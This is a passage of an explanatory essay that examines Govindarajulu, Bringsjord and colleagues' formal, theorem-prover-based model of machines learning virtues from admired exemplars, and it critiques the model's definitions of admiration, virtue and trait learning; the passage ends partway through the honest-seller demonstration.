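# Engineering virtuous machines through moral exemplars: the proposal of Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues

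## The proposal, and the moral theory and logic behind it

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral reasoning or moral behaviour into machines. Most formal work in the field has drawn on consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. In 2018 and 2019, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues turned to virtue ethics, which starts from good character. They proposed that a machine could identify agents it admires, work out what those agents habitually do, and adopt those habits. They expressed this in a formal logic precisely enough for a theorem prover to run one small example about an honest seller.

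*One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* was the first version of the proposal, written in May 2018 for a computing and philosophy conference in Warsaw that June. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) all worked at the AI & Reasoning Lab of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. In December they posted a fuller draft, *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018). The final paper appeared under that title in January 2019 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society in Honolulu (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2019). Vasanth Sarathy of the Human Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University joined them as a fourth author. The final paper is seven pages long, and in it they call the formalization "embryonic".

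They set out to answer two questions: when can we say that an agent is virtuous, and what is a virtue? They asked neither in the May version, which stopped once the machine had learned a trait. Their answers in the published paper are abstract, as they say themselves, and amount to counting who admires whom and who has which traits.

### Virtue ethics as something to formalize

*Virtue Ethics* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the three families with an example in which someone plainly needs help. A utilitarian, the best-known kind of consequentialist, will point out that helping maximizes well-being. A deontologist will point to a moral rule, such as doing to others as you would have them do to you, and a virtue ethicist will say that helping would be charitable or benevolent. All three would help, and all three can talk about virtues, but consequentialists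 define virtues as traits that yield good results, and deontologists define them as the traits of people who reliably do their duty. Virtue ethicists treat virtue as basic and use it to explain other moral notions.

Govindarajulu and colleagues summarize virtue ethics in the principle that the best action in a situation is the one a virtuous person would perform, where a virtuous person has learned and internalized a set of habits or traits. Most virtue ethicists mean more than this by virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a virtue goes deeper than a habit such as drinking tea because it includes what a person notices, feels and counts as a reason. On this account, a trader who deals honestly only for fear of being caught does not have the virtue of honesty. Full virtue also needs practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to judge well what a situation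 calls for. The short definition leaves out both reasons and judgement, which will matter because the formalization treats a trait as a type of situation paired with a type of action.

Defenders of virtue ethics might object that a theory about persons and their traits is unsuited to formalization. Govindarajulu and colleagues grant that virtue ethics is harder to formalize than the other two families of ethical theory, but they did it because virtue ethics could not otherwise compete as a basis for morally competent machines. In the May version they added that machines do not yet understand anything informal, and cited Apple's assistant Siri as evidence. That reason is weaker now that chatbots can discuss Aristotle in plain prose. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler 2019), a later overview of the logic, gives a better one. It requires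 that a system reasoning about an ethically charged case be able to present its reasoning in a form people can verify, a requirement that a formal proof meets.

The positive case for virtuous robots is short. It rests on a list by the philosopher Mark Alfano. Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, named nine claims that virtue ethicists cannot give up without giving up the theory. The published AIES paper quotes four of them:

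- **Stability.** Someone who has a virtue now will, other things being equal, still have it later.
- **Consistency.** Someone whose virtue is sensitive to a certain reason will, other things being equal, respond to that reason in most contexts.
- **Explanatory power.** A person's virtue sometimes helps to explain what that person does.
- **Predictive power.** Some virtues, which Alfano calls high-fidelity, allow nearly certain predictions of behaviour. Low-fidelity virtues allow only weak ones.

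Honesty is a high-fidelity virtue in this scheme, so a person who refrains from stealing in only 70 percent of the cases where theft is possible is not honest. Charity is low-fidelity, and giving 20 percent of the time could be enough. Govindarajulu and colleagues suggest that, if the four conditions hold, people might find virtuous robots easier to understand and deal with than consequentialist or deontological ones.

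Alfano drew up the list to identify exactly what a body of social psychology threatens. Situationists hold that trivial features of a situation, such as ambient smells or the presence of bystanders, predict behaviour better than character does. They note that correlations between measured traits and behaviour reach at most about 0.3, while the pressures in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment led roughly two thirds of participants to obey completely. Alfano counts consistency, explanatory power and predictive power among the claims under attack, and these are three of the four that the AIES paper relies on. But the evidence is about people, so it does not apply to a machine built to have stable traits. It could even be a reason to expect steadier virtue from robots than from humans.

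The comparison with other robots is weaker. A robot that obeyed fixed rules would also be stable and easy to predict, and Govindarajulu and colleagues offer no argument or experiment showing that a virtuous one would be easier to predict. They present the point only as an initial motivation. They also state that they do not advocate virtue ethics over the other families of ethical theory and aim only to formalize one version of it.

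The philosopher Thomas Hurka had already formally defined virtue as the love of good states of affairs or the hatred of bad ones. Virtues then count as good states of affairs themselves, so the definition can apply to its own results. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues admired this account but did not adopt it, because someone has to specify the basic goods and evils first, it looks reducible to consequentialism, and they could not see how to automate it. They instead based their theory on exemplars, people whom others identify as morally good through admiration and then study and imitate. The first two objections to Hurka's account may also apply to this theory, since its definition of admiration depends on a function that assigns numbers to good and bad states. Drawing on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, they note that exemplary persons are central to Confucian, Aristotelian and Buddhist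 ethics, so a theory built around them is not an eccentric choice.

### Zagzebski's exemplarism

The moral theory behind the proposal is Linda Zagzebski's. In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, Zagzebski (2010) proposed a theory that starts by pointing at particular people. Moral theories usually start instead from one basic concept, such as human nature, reason or pleasure, which critics then attack.

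The model is direct reference, an account of meaning that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. Zagzebski (2013), in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, explains it by contrasting "hammer" with "water". To talk about hammers, people have to grasp a description, and whatever fits it is a hammer. But they can point at some water and use the word to mean whatever is the same liquid as that. They did this long before anyone had heard of H2O, and could do it even while believing false things about water. Not every speaker has to be good at recognizing water, as long as some people in the community are. Chemists could later discover what water is because the word already referred to it.

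"Good person" is supposed to work in the same way. Good persons are persons like *that*, where "that" points to someone such as Francis of Assisi or Confucius, and we can point to them without first knowing what makes them good. Other moral terms are then defined by reference to such people. A virtue is a trait we admire in them, a right act in given circumstances is the one they would judge to be favoured by the balance of reasons, and a good life is one they desire.

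In Zagzebski's theory, we identify exemplars through admiration. She thinks admiration can be mistaken but is generally trustworthy when people still feel it after reflection and it withstands criticism from others. It can also be educated, since we learn whom to admire partly from the reactions of those around us. This doesn't guarantee that our admiration is correct, but Zagzebski replies that we have no guarantee for eyesight or memory either.

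Zagzebski's two papers differ somewhat on how badly admiration could go wrong. In both, Zagzebski accepts that we can be mistaken about an individual exemplar, just as we can mistake some other liquid for water. In 2010 Zagzebski also allowed that a whole community might be so wrong about its exemplars that even its concept of the good is mistaken. By 2013 Zagzebski thought that we could not be mistaken about most exemplars, and that people who routinely pointed to the brutal and greedy would mean something different by "good". The later position protects the theory from wholesale error, but makes it hard to say what such a community has got wrong.

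Critics have also questioned the theory's reliance on admiration. Wilson and Watson, in *Review Essay*, a discussion of Zagzebski's 2017 book on the theory, count the fallibility of admiration among the theory's important challenges. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, asks how admiration can ground our moral practices if we can identify exemplars only because we already understand moral concepts. Zagzebski would have to answer that the emotion comes first and the concepts later, which is at least arguable for a child. A machine has no such emotion, so its designers must supply some standard of good action before it can admire anyone.

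Once people have picked out exemplars, finding out what makes them good is partly empirical. Zagzebski gives stories about exemplars the role that observation has in chemistry, and she also welcomes evidence from psychology and neuroscience. A study by Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig, cited in the 2010 paper, suggests that there are just, brave and caring types of exemplar. Exemplars might also turn out to share no deep psychological structure, in which case "good person" would be less like "water" and more like "tasty drink". Zagzebski calls these testable hypotheses, though deciding which properties count as deep is not an empirical matter.

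Two of Zagzebski's cautions bear directly on any attempt to program the theory. First, learners should try primarily to acquire the exemplar's character and only secondarily to imitate particular acts, because an exemplar's act may be wrong or too difficult for someone else. Second, a moral theory is like a map of the world, which gives understanding but not directions across town. A robot needs such directions, but Zagzebski says they require a manual, and that exemplarism, with the help of stories, yields only a vague one.

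### Two steps and three requirements

Govindarajulu and colleagues reduce the theory to an informal version with two steps:

1. An agent *a* perceives an agent *b* performing an action, and this causes admiration in *a*.
2. Agent *a* then studies *b* and tries to learn what traits *b* has, meaning habits or dispositions.

The second step follows Zagzebski's advice to put character before acts. The first step omits reflection and criticism by others, which were Zagzebski's grounds for trusting admiration. It also begins from a single act, whereas Zagzebski had considered building a theory on exemplary acts and judged that pointing to a few of them would not help. The formalization comes somewhat closer to her view by requiring repeated admiration before anyone counts as an exemplar.

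The authors derive from the two steps three things that a formalization must contain: a formal account of emotions, particularly admiration; a way to represent traits; and a process for learning traits, rather than single actions, from a small number of observations. Govindarajulu and colleagues had listed only two requirements in May 2018. That list did not include a separate requirement for representing traits, and its requirement about learning did not mention a small number of observations.

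### The logic

All of this needs a language that can express who did what, when, and what others believed about it. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues used one they already had, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). They and their collaborators had earlier used it or related systems to model the doctrine of double effect (a principle about when an act with both good and bad effects is permissible), the false-belief task (a psychological test of whether someone understands that another person's belief is mistaken) and akrasia, or weakness of will.

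DCEC sorts the things it describes into kinds, much as a typed programming language does. *Agents* are actors, human or not. An *action type* is something an agent can do, considered in the abstract, such as running. When a particular agent does it, the result is an *action*, and actions are one kind of *event*. A *fluent* is a state of the world that can start or stop holding, such as "the child is safe". This part of the language comes mostly from the event calculus, an older formalism for commonsense reasoning about time and change. Its basic expressions read as follows:

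| Expression | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| action(*a*, α) | agent *a*'s carrying out of action type α |
| happens(*e*, *t*) | event *e* happens at time *t* |
| holds(*f*, *t*) | fluent *f* holds at time *t* |
| **B**(*a*, *t*, φ) | agent *a* believes at time *t* that φ |

The last line is the cognitive part. The symbol φ stands for any statement in the language, including another statement about belief, so DCEC can express that Ann believes that Bob believes the child is safe. Similar operators cover knowledge, perception, desire, intention and communication. DCEC also has an operator for obligation, the "deontic" part of its name, but the definitions of admiration and traits do not use it. Every operator includes a time because, as Govindarajulu and colleagues explain, what matters morally is what an agent believed and intended when it acted.

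Belief and knowledge need special operators because ordinary first-order logic mishandles them. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) shows this with a murder case. A detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe is the owner, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. First-order logic allows one term to replace another wherever both refer to the same thing, so "Moe" can replace "the owner of the knife". It then follows that the detective knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the premise that he does not. DCEC blocks the replacement inside a statement about what someone knows or believes.

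In DCEC, the meaning of an operator such as **B**, for belief, lies in the rules of proof that govern it, which set out what one may infer from statements containing it. DCEC's designers reject the possible-worlds approach used in many logics of belief, where a person believes something if it is true in every world compatible with their beliefs. One of DCEC's rules covers communication and says that if *s* tells *h* that φ, then *h* believes that *s* believes φ. As written, the rule applies even if the listener suspects a lie. An advantage of defining operators by rules is that anyone can add a new one by supplying rules for it, as Govindarajulu and colleagues later do for traits.

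Under the main rule for belief, if an agent believes certain statements and φ follows from them, the agent believes φ at any later time. Such an agent draws every such inference and never forgets a belief. Govindarajulu and colleagues concede that normal humans are not like this and offer the rule as a model of idealized reasoners such as organizations. The rule also has no provision for dropping beliefs, which is awkward in a formalization of exemplarism, where a learner has to be able to discover that an admired person was not so good after all.

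## How the machine decides whom to admire

A machine has to identify good people before it can learn from them. Govindarajulu and colleagues give every act a number for how much good it does, use that number to define admiration, and then count instances of admiration to determine who is an exemplar, who is virtuous and what a virtue is.

### The utility of an act

The number comes from a utility function μ, which gives each fluent at each time a value, positive for good states and negative for bad ones. An act takes its value from the fluents it starts and the fluents it ends. If event *e* happens at time *t*, and *H* is the horizon (the last moment anyone takes into account), the total utility of the event is:

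ν(*e*, *t*) = Σ from *y* = *t* + 1 to *H* of [ Σ μ(*f*, *y*) over every *f* that *e* starts − Σ μ(*f*, *y*) over every *f* that *e* ends ]

The total is the value of the states that the event started minus the value of the states that it ended, summed over every step after the event. Ending a bad state counts as a gain, because subtracting a negative number raises the total.

If a passer-by jumps into a river and pulls out a child, the rescue starts two fluents: "the child is safe", worth +5 a step, and "the coat is ruined", worth −1 a step. Over a horizon of two steps, the total is 2 × (5 − 1) = 8. If the passer-by jumps in but fails to reach the child, only "the coat is ruined" starts, and the total is −2.

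An act's score depends on the horizon *H*, and Govindarajulu and colleagues give no rule for choosing it. A vaccination that causes pain worth −3 at the first step and gives protection worth +1 at every step scores −1 over two steps and +1 over four. The score also includes the full value of a state up to the horizon, even if something else ends that state sooner. If the child falls back into the river after one step, the rescue still scores 8. Prevention seems to score zero. A lifeguard who steers a child away from the bank before any danger arises starts no new state and ends none, at least on the most natural description.

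### The definition of admiration

Govindarajulu and colleagues based their account of admiration on the OCC model, which Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988 and which many computer scientists have adopted. The model sorts emotions into 22 types according to what a person is reacting to. Joy, for example, is being pleased about an event that is desirable for oneself, and gloating is being pleased about an event that is undesirable for someone else. Admiration is approving of someone else's praiseworthy action. Being pleased or displeased is a primitive, which means the model does not define it further, and the formalization represents it with the symbol Θ (theta).

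Under the published definition, *a* admires *b*'s action α at time *t* if and only if two conditions hold:

1. *a* is pleased at time *t*′, written Θ(*a*, *t*′).
2. *a* believes at time *t* that *b* is someone else, that *b* performed α at the earlier time *t*′, and that the total utility of this act at *t* is above zero.

Because the utility test is part of what *a* believes, admiration can be mistaken. An agent who thinks a bogus charity feeds people can admire the fraudster who runs it.

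Θ is included because agents differ in how readily they respond. In May 2018 Govindarajulu and colleagues explained that an agent is easily swayed by events if Θ always holds for it, and never emotional if Θ never does. But Θ depends only on an agent and a time, not on what the agent is pleased about, so someone in a good mood because of the weather satisfies it as well as someone moved by a rescue.

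The published formula also seems to contain a slip. It uses *t* for the time of admiring and *t*′ for the earlier time of the act, yet it requires the admirer to be pleased at *t*′ and uses the utility of the act at *t*. The May version gave the two letters the opposite roles, so these two terms were probably not updated with the rest. Read literally, the formula would prevent people from admiring an act they heard about years later, unless they happened to be pleased when it took place. That would rule out much of what Zagzebski expects people to learn from stories.

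A deeper difficulty is that the formalization changes the meaning of "praiseworthy". In the OCC model, people use their goals to judge how desirable an event is and their standards to judge how praiseworthy an action is. The formalization leaves out standards and counts an action as good if its effects add up to more than zero.

### A rescuer, a failed rescuer and a donor

Adding a third person, a donor, to the river example shows the effect of that choice. The donor feeds a family only to be seen doing it, and is so rich that the cost of the gift is negligible. Suppose that "the family is fed" is worth +3 per step.

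| Act | Fluents it starts (value per step) | Total over two steps | Can an agent admire it (2019)? | Can an agent admire it (May 2018)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rescue | child safe (+5), coat ruined (−1) | 8 | yes | no |
| Failed rescue | coat ruined (−1) | −2 | no | no |
| Gift made for show | family fed (+3) | 6 | yes | yes |

The last column differs because the May 2018 definition also required the admirer to believe that the act started no fluent with a negative value. The ruined coat therefore disqualifies the rescuer, leaving the donor as the only one of the three whom anyone could admire. Govindarajulu and colleagues were right to drop this condition, since its result also depends on wording. If the rescue ends "the coat is in good condition" (+1) instead of starting "the coat is ruined" (−1), the total is still 8, but the act starts no negative fluent and the rescuer passes.

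The published definition still gets the other two cases wrong by the standards of exemplarism. Zagzebski admires Robert Falcon Scott, whose expedition to the South Pole in 1912 ended in the death of the whole party, but the expedition's total utility would be negative on almost any choice of numbers. As for the donor, Stueber reports that in Zagzebski's theory we admire people less when we realize they acted mainly from selfish motives, and the formula doesn't take motives into account.

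DCEC has operators for intention and desire, so the definition could have referred to motives. It could require the admirer to believe that the agent intended a good state, whether or not it came about. The failed rescuer would then qualify. Excluding the donor is harder, because the donor also intends to feed the family, as a means to being seen. The definition would have to distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else.

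Luck creates a similar problem. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for uncertainty, and the utility formula contains no probabilities. Someone who gambles recklessly with other people's lives and wins therefore scores better than someone who takes a sensible risk and loses.

### From admiration to virtue

The remaining definitions involve counting. In the table below, ↔ means "if and only if", ∃!*n* means "for exactly *n*" and ∃≥*n* means "for at least *n*". The expression admires(*l*, *e*, α) stands for *l* admiring *e* for doing α, and τ stands for a trait, which is a type of situation paired with a type of action.

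| Term | Formula | Description in the authors' prose |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | Exemplar(*e*, *l*) ↔ ∃!*n* *t* . ∃α . holds(admires(*l*, *e*, α), *t*) | *e* triggers admiration in the learner *l* *n* times or more |
| *n*-virtuous person | **V***ₙ*(*s*) ↔ ∃≥*n* *a* : Exemplar(*s*, *a*) | *n* agents consider *s* an exemplar |
| *n*-virtue | **G***ₙ*(τ) ↔ ∃≥*n* *a* : **Trait**(τ, *a*) | at least *n* virtuous agents have the trait |

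The formula for an exemplar does not match its description. It requires exactly *n* occasions of admiration, so if *n* is 3, a person whom the learner admires on four occasions is not an exemplar. This is easy to fix by writing ∃≥*n*, as in the next two definitions.

Other problems remain after that repair. The formula counts times, not acts, so one rescue that the learner recalls with pleasure on three occasions counts as much as three rescues. It also doesn't record when someone is an exemplar, although Govindarajulu and colleagues write that this status can change over time. They mention that contempt, like admiration, plays a foundational role in exemplarism, but they do not define it. The formula therefore counts nothing against a person, and someone who does three kind things and a hundred cruel ones is still an exemplar.

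The formal definition of a virtuous person also departs from exemplarism, though less obviously, because it treats admiration as what makes people good rather than as a way of finding them. For Zagzebski, we identify some good people by admiring them, much as we identify some water by pointing at it, and "good person" then covers everyone of the same kind. A hermit whom nobody has met could therefore be good, just as undiscovered water is still water. The formal definition requires *n* admirers, so the hermit, who has none, is not virtuous.

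The mismatch in the definition of a virtue is the most serious. The prose refers to traits of virtuous agents, but the formula counts any agents who have the trait. Suppose that *n* sellers in a market habitually describe old goods as new. Their habit is then an *n*-virtue. The repair is to add the missing condition, with ∧ for "and" and *m* for the number of admirers that a virtuous person needs:

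**G***ₙ*(τ) ↔ ∃≥*n* *a* : (**V***ₘ*(*a*) ∧ **Trait**(τ, *a*))

The dishonest sellers now count only if enough people regard them as exemplars. But if *n* virtuous people all drink tea in the morning, doing so still counts as a virtue. Zagzebski avoids this by defining a virtue as a trait that we admire in an admirable person. The formalization could come closer to her definition by requiring that others admire the person for the trait's action. This is possible because admires(*a*, *b*, α) already records the type of action.

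### Whether the model is consequentialist

These repairs keep the utility test. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, objected that a model which defines emotions by the utility of consequences seems to be driven by consequentialism rather than virtue ethics. Zagzebski's view draws support from stories of heroes and saints, but Stenseke thinks this model gives machines a formal way to admire excellent consequentialists.

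Stenseke treats being pleased as dependent on the act's utility, which is not quite right, because being pleased (Θ) and the utility test are separate conditions. The objection still holds, since no agent can admire an act that it believes has negative total utility. It applies even more clearly to the May 2018 version, in which Govindarajulu and colleagues calculated the value of a state by adding up its value for every agent, as a classical utilitarian would.

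The model is only partly consequentialist. The machine does not look for the act with the highest total utility, and the general definition of a trait does not mention utility. But the form of honesty it learns in the demonstration applies only when it believes that the true statement has a total utility above zero. Consequences can therefore affect when it acts on a trait as well as whom it learns from. A consequentialist could also accept the whole procedure as a practical way of acquiring useful habits, so learning traits does not by itself make the model a version of virtue ethics.

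The objection is awkward for Govindarajulu and colleagues because they had raised it against Thomas Hurka's account of virtue as the love of good states of affairs or the hatred of bad ones. Their own account also starts from good and bad states, to which it assigns numbers.

Hurka's account handles the cases above better because it judges whether people are virtuous by their attitudes to good and evil rather than by the results of their acts. The failed rescuer showed a virtue by loving a good state of affairs, the child's safety. The donor who cares only about applause did not show one, unless applause is among the basic goods.

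A defender could reply that the utility function can encode any values, including those of a virtue ethicist. Adding a fluent "the passer-by has risked her life for the child", worth +4 a step, brings the failed rescue to 6. Adding "the donor has used the family for show", worth −4 a step, brings the gift to −2, so both verdicts are now right. Philosophers call this kind of move consequentializing, and the reply is correct about what the formula can express.

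Whoever chose those numbers already knew that the rescuer was admirable and the donor was not. The machine's admiration would then only reflect a moral judgement its designers had made. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the nature and source of the utility functions to future research. This question is central to exemplarism because Zagzebski identifies exemplars without a prior standard of good, and then defines a good state of affairs as one at which admirable people aim. In the formalization, the good states have to be specified before the machine can identify admirable people.

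Taking the utility function from the aims of exemplars would restore Zagzebski's order, but it looks circular, because the machine needs the function to find the exemplars. Designers could break the circle by naming a few exemplars themselves, estimating the function from what those people aim at, and using it to find others. This seems the most promising way to keep the formula in a theory that begins by pointing at people. It would work only if the designers, or the public they consult, admire the right people to begin with.

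### Whether admiration is a reliable guide

Kotsonis (2020), in *On the Limitations of Moral Exemplarism*, argues that a society's norms largely determine whom its members admire. Classical Athenians admired men who owned slaves and did not hold it against them. Anyone who worked out right and wrong from those men's lives would have concluded that slavery was at least acceptable. In Nazi Germany, many people admired Hitler and would have taken his life as the model of a good one. Kotsonis objects that because admiration varies between cultures, it cannot lead people in every culture to the same moral truths. The objection does not assume that morality itself varies.

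Kotsonis makes a parallel argument about gender. In Homer, the exemplary man, Ulysses, is clever and brave, while the exemplary woman, Penelope, is patient and loyal to her husband. Hollywood has followed a similar pattern. Kotsonis cites a count of 24 films with women as police action heroes and 267 that starred only men. If boys mostly admire men and girls mostly admire women, they will learn different virtues, and exemplarism will appear to justify the difference.

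Zagzebski replies that admiration deserves trust only after reflection. In a passage from her 2017 book that Kotsonis quotes, she applies this to a conscientious Nazi who admires Hitler. He would compare Hitler with other people he admired, and his own reaction with the emotions of others he trusted. Her hypothesis is that this would have revealed that something was wrong with Hitler, but she admits that she cannot be certain.

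Kotsonis answers that only a small minority of Germans saw through the propaganda, and that these were presumably the most virtuous people, who needed exemplars least. Stueber adds that people tend to trust members of their own group, so a Nazi who consulted those he trusted would mostly have consulted other Nazis.

This is a strong argument against relying on trusted companions, but it is weaker against the other comparison. A man who admired both Hitler and a gentle, truthful grandmother had some grounds for doubt, even if he never used them. Reflection could also help a reader of Homer who admires Penelope's loyalty to ask why Ulysses should not be loyal too. Kotsonis's evidence, which is mostly about whom people admire in practice, shows that reflection is rare or often fails. That matters a great deal for moral education, but the evidence does not show that people who had reflected carefully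 would still differ as much in whom they admire.

The formalized machine cannot use this reply as it stands, because it does not reflect. DCEC can express one agent's belief that another does not admire Hitler, but the formalization has no rule for withdrawing admiration because of that belief. Zagzebski also denies, in another passage quoted in Kotsonis, that a democratic vote determines who is a good person. The definition of an *n*-virtuous person comes close to such a vote, with a fixed number of admirers as the quota. Millions of Germans were pleased by what Hitler did and believed that it did good, so with the exemplar formula repaired he would have been *n*-virtuous for a very large *n*. Designers could prevent the machine from admiring Hitler, however popular he was, by giving persecution a hugely negative value and making sure that the machine believed it. Its judgment of him would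 then depend on its designers' moral knowledge rather than on any exemplar.

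## How the machine learns a trait, and the honesty demonstration

Once the machine classifies someone as an exemplar, it observes that person and copies their traits. For this, Govindarajulu and colleagues had to define a trait, give a rule for adopting one, and explain how a few observations can support a general habit.

### Traits and the learning rule

A situation σ (sigma) is a collection of formulas that describe which fluents hold at a given time, along with any background constraints. A trait ⟨σ, α⟩ pairs a situation σ with an action type α. An agent has this trait as an *m*-trait if it has performed α in at least *m* situations that σ generalizes. For example, if a baker gives a loaf to a hungry customer on three evenings, giving bread to hungry customers is one of the baker's 3-traits.

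Under the first of two learning formulas, an agent learns a trait if and only if it regards someone as an exemplar and believes that person has the trait.

The second formula turns the learned trait into action, with *l* for the learner:

LearnTrait(*l*, ⟨σ, α⟩, *t*) → (σ → happens(action(*l*, α), *t*))

A learner with the trait therefore performs α whenever σ holds. For example, a learner who regards the baker as an exemplar and knows about the three gifts will give bread to every hungry customer.

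This makes the learned trait stricter than the baker's. The baker had to give only three times to count as having the trait, but the learner has to give every time. That strictness suits a high-fidelity virtue such as honesty but not a low-fidelity one such as charity, because a learner with a small shop would soon run out of stock.

The second formula also states that the action *happens*, not that the learner intends it or ought to do it, although DCEC has operators for both. The learner therefore can't decide against acting on a trait or fail to act on it through weakness of will. If it has run out of bread, the formula still implies that it gives some away, which contradicts the facts.

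The definition of a trait requires the agent to perform an action, but some virtues consist largely in not doing things. A discreet person, for example, hears gossip and does not repeat it. Designers could add "keeping quiet" as an action type, but they would then have to distinguish discretion from having nothing to say.

### How the machine generalizes

Govindarajulu and colleagues chose generalization as the learning method because people often learn virtues from very few examples, which they doubted that statistical methods could handle. Their first illustration starts with two rules and derives a third:

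- talkingWith(jack) → Honesty
- talkingWith(jill) → Honesty
- Generalization: ∀*x*. talkingWith(*x*) → Honesty

The symbol ∀*x* means "for every *x*", so a learner that has seen honesty towards Jack and Jill concludes that it should be honest with anyone it talks to.

One way to do this is anti-unification, a technique that researchers have used to build computer programs from a few examples. It takes several expressions and looks for a pattern that yields each of them when its variables are replaced. It generalizes hungry(jack) and hungry(jill) to hungry(*x*). It generalizes likes(jill, jack) and likes(jill, jim) to likes(jill, *x*), because replacing *x* with jack gives the first expression and replacing it with jim gives the second.

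In higher-order anti-unification, a variable can also replace a relation. The expressions likes(jill, jack) and loves(jill, jim) then become *P*(jill, *x*), which means that Jill stands in some relation to someone. This pattern also covers people Jill hates. If the learner used it as the situation for a trait picked up from how an exemplar treats Jill's friends, the trait would also apply to her enemies.

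The formal definition of generalization doesn't prevent this, because it counts any set of formulas as a generalization of the observed ones if the observed ones follow from it. In the first illustration, the statement "Honesty" alone would also qualify, since it implies both of the original rules. Standard versions of anti-unification find the most specific pattern that fits, and the definition needs a similar restriction.

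A logical problem appears when the definition is combined with the definition of a trait, and Govindarajulu and colleagues do not discuss it. The illustration generalizes whole rules, but the definition of a trait generalizes the situations by themselves. Suppose the situations are "talking with Jack" and "talking with Jill". A complete statement from which both follow is "talking with everyone". As the "if" clause of a rule, it gives:

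(∀*x*. talkingWith(*x*)) → Honesty

This rule requires honesty only when the learner is talking with everyone at once. The intended rule is:

∀*x*. (talkingWith(*x*) → Honesty)

The brackets matter because they determine how much of the rule "for every *x*" covers. In the intended rule it covers the whole conditional, so talking with any one person is enough to trigger the rule. The fix is to keep talkingWith(*x*) as an open pattern while forming the rule, and to add "for every *x*" only afterwards.

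Generalizing situations and actions separately creates a second difficulty for honesty. If a seller says "broken" about a broken item and "unbroken" about an unbroken one, the two situations generalize to "*x* holds" and the two actions to "say *y*", but nothing makes *x* and *y* the same. The machine therefore learns a habit of saying anything, true or false. The seller is honest because the statements match the facts, and the machine can preserve that match only by generalizing each situation together with its action.

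### Bad habits, rare honesty and conflicting virtues

Even when the generalizations are correct, the learning rule gives bad results in some simple cases. The cases below apply the published definitions as written, but do not come from Govindarajulu and colleagues.

Suppose the generous baker also smokes after every meal and shouts at the apprentice whenever the bread burns. A learner who believes this will adopt both habits. The baker became an exemplar because of the gifts, but the rule applies to all of the baker's traits, whether or not they prompted the admiration. Zagzebski expects some inquiry into which of an exemplar's properties make that person good, and the formal rule leaves this out.

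As with the definition of a virtue, it would help to require admiration for the action in question. This needs only one more condition:

∃*t*′. holds(admires(*l*, *e*, α), *t*′)

The learner would then copy the gifts but not the shouting, as long as it believed that shouting did more harm than good. But it would also miss good habits whose individual acts seem to achieve nothing, such as keeping a promise to someone who has forgotten it.

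A seller might tell the truth about 3 items and lie about 97. If *m* is 3, truthfulness and lying are both 3-traits of this seller. If admiring someone three times is enough to make them an exemplar, a learner who admired the three true answers will adopt both traits, because the lies don't disqualify the seller.

The May 2018 version was better on this point. Govindarajulu and colleagues required the agent to perform the action in a "large fraction" of the situations, so an agent that was truthful in only 3 percent of them would fail. They also required the agent to have alternatives, which would exclude a seller who tells the truth only because a lie is impossible. The idea was sound, although the condition mistakenly put the fraction at far more than 1.

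They don't explain why they dropped it, but the reason may have been that counting suits a theorem prover. Three recorded observations are enough to prove that someone did something at least three times, whereas proving that they usually do it takes a full record of the times they didn't. DCEC also has no way to withdraw a conclusion, so once the prover has derived truthfulness from three observations, it keeps that conclusion even if 97 lies are recorded.

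Good traits can also conflict. Suppose the learner has acquired two habits from an exemplar who is both candid and tactful. It gives its opinion when a friend asks for it, and it withholds an opinion that would hurt a friend. If a friend then asks what it thinks of their terrible painting, the rule implies that the learner both gives its opinion and withholds it. Nobody can do both, so the theory is inconsistent. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover could then prove that the learner performs any action at all.

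The formalization does not rank traits. The May version defined an action as consistent with a situation if adding the action to the situation's description produces no contradiction. The published paper omits this definition, but it would not have been enough to choose between conflicting traits, because candour and tact are each consistent with the friend's question and produce a contradiction only when combined. Virtue ethicists leave such conflicts to practical wisdom. In a later overview of the logic, Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote that a reasoner should be able to find the most ethical action in a situation, but the trait rule gives it no way to compare two actions.

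Changing "happens" to "intends" in the rule would be a useful start, because a learner can have two incompatible intentions without a contradiction in its description of the world. Designers would then have to add a way to choose between the intentions.

### The honest seller

The demonstration avoids these difficulties because it involves one exemplar, one trait and no conflict. The May version contained a similar example, worked out on paper, with broken and unbroken goods. For the published version, Govindarajulu and colleagues used old and new goods and ran the example on ShadowProver, the theorem prover Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had introduced in their work on double effect.

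ShadowProver takes a set of assumptions and a goal, and looks for a proof of the goal. RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver*, a short description by the Rensselaer group, sets out the procedure:

1. The program replaces every statement about belief, knowledge and the like with a simple symbol, which the group calls its shadow.
2. It passes the result to SNARK, an existing prover for first-order logic.
3. If SNARK finds a proof, the program stops. If not, it uses DCEC's rules to add new consequences to the assumptions, and starts again.

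If it has no new consequences to add, it reports failure. The shadows prevent the faulty substitution in the murder case because once "the detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife" has become a single symbol, SNARK cannot replace any of the words inside it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had considered two other methods. Treating belief as an ordinary predicate is faster but leads to contradictions, and encoding all the proof rules in first-order logic is accurate but "excruciatingly slow".

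Users can add new rules to ShadowProver, and Govindarajulu and colleagues added theirs for traits. In the simulation, agent *a* has a new item *x* and an old item *y*, and truthfully reports the condition of each. Agent *d* observes this. The paper prints five input formulas:

| Label | Content |
|---|---|
| P1 | The learner believes that *a* knew *x* was new and knew *y* was old |
| P2 | *a* says that *x* is new |
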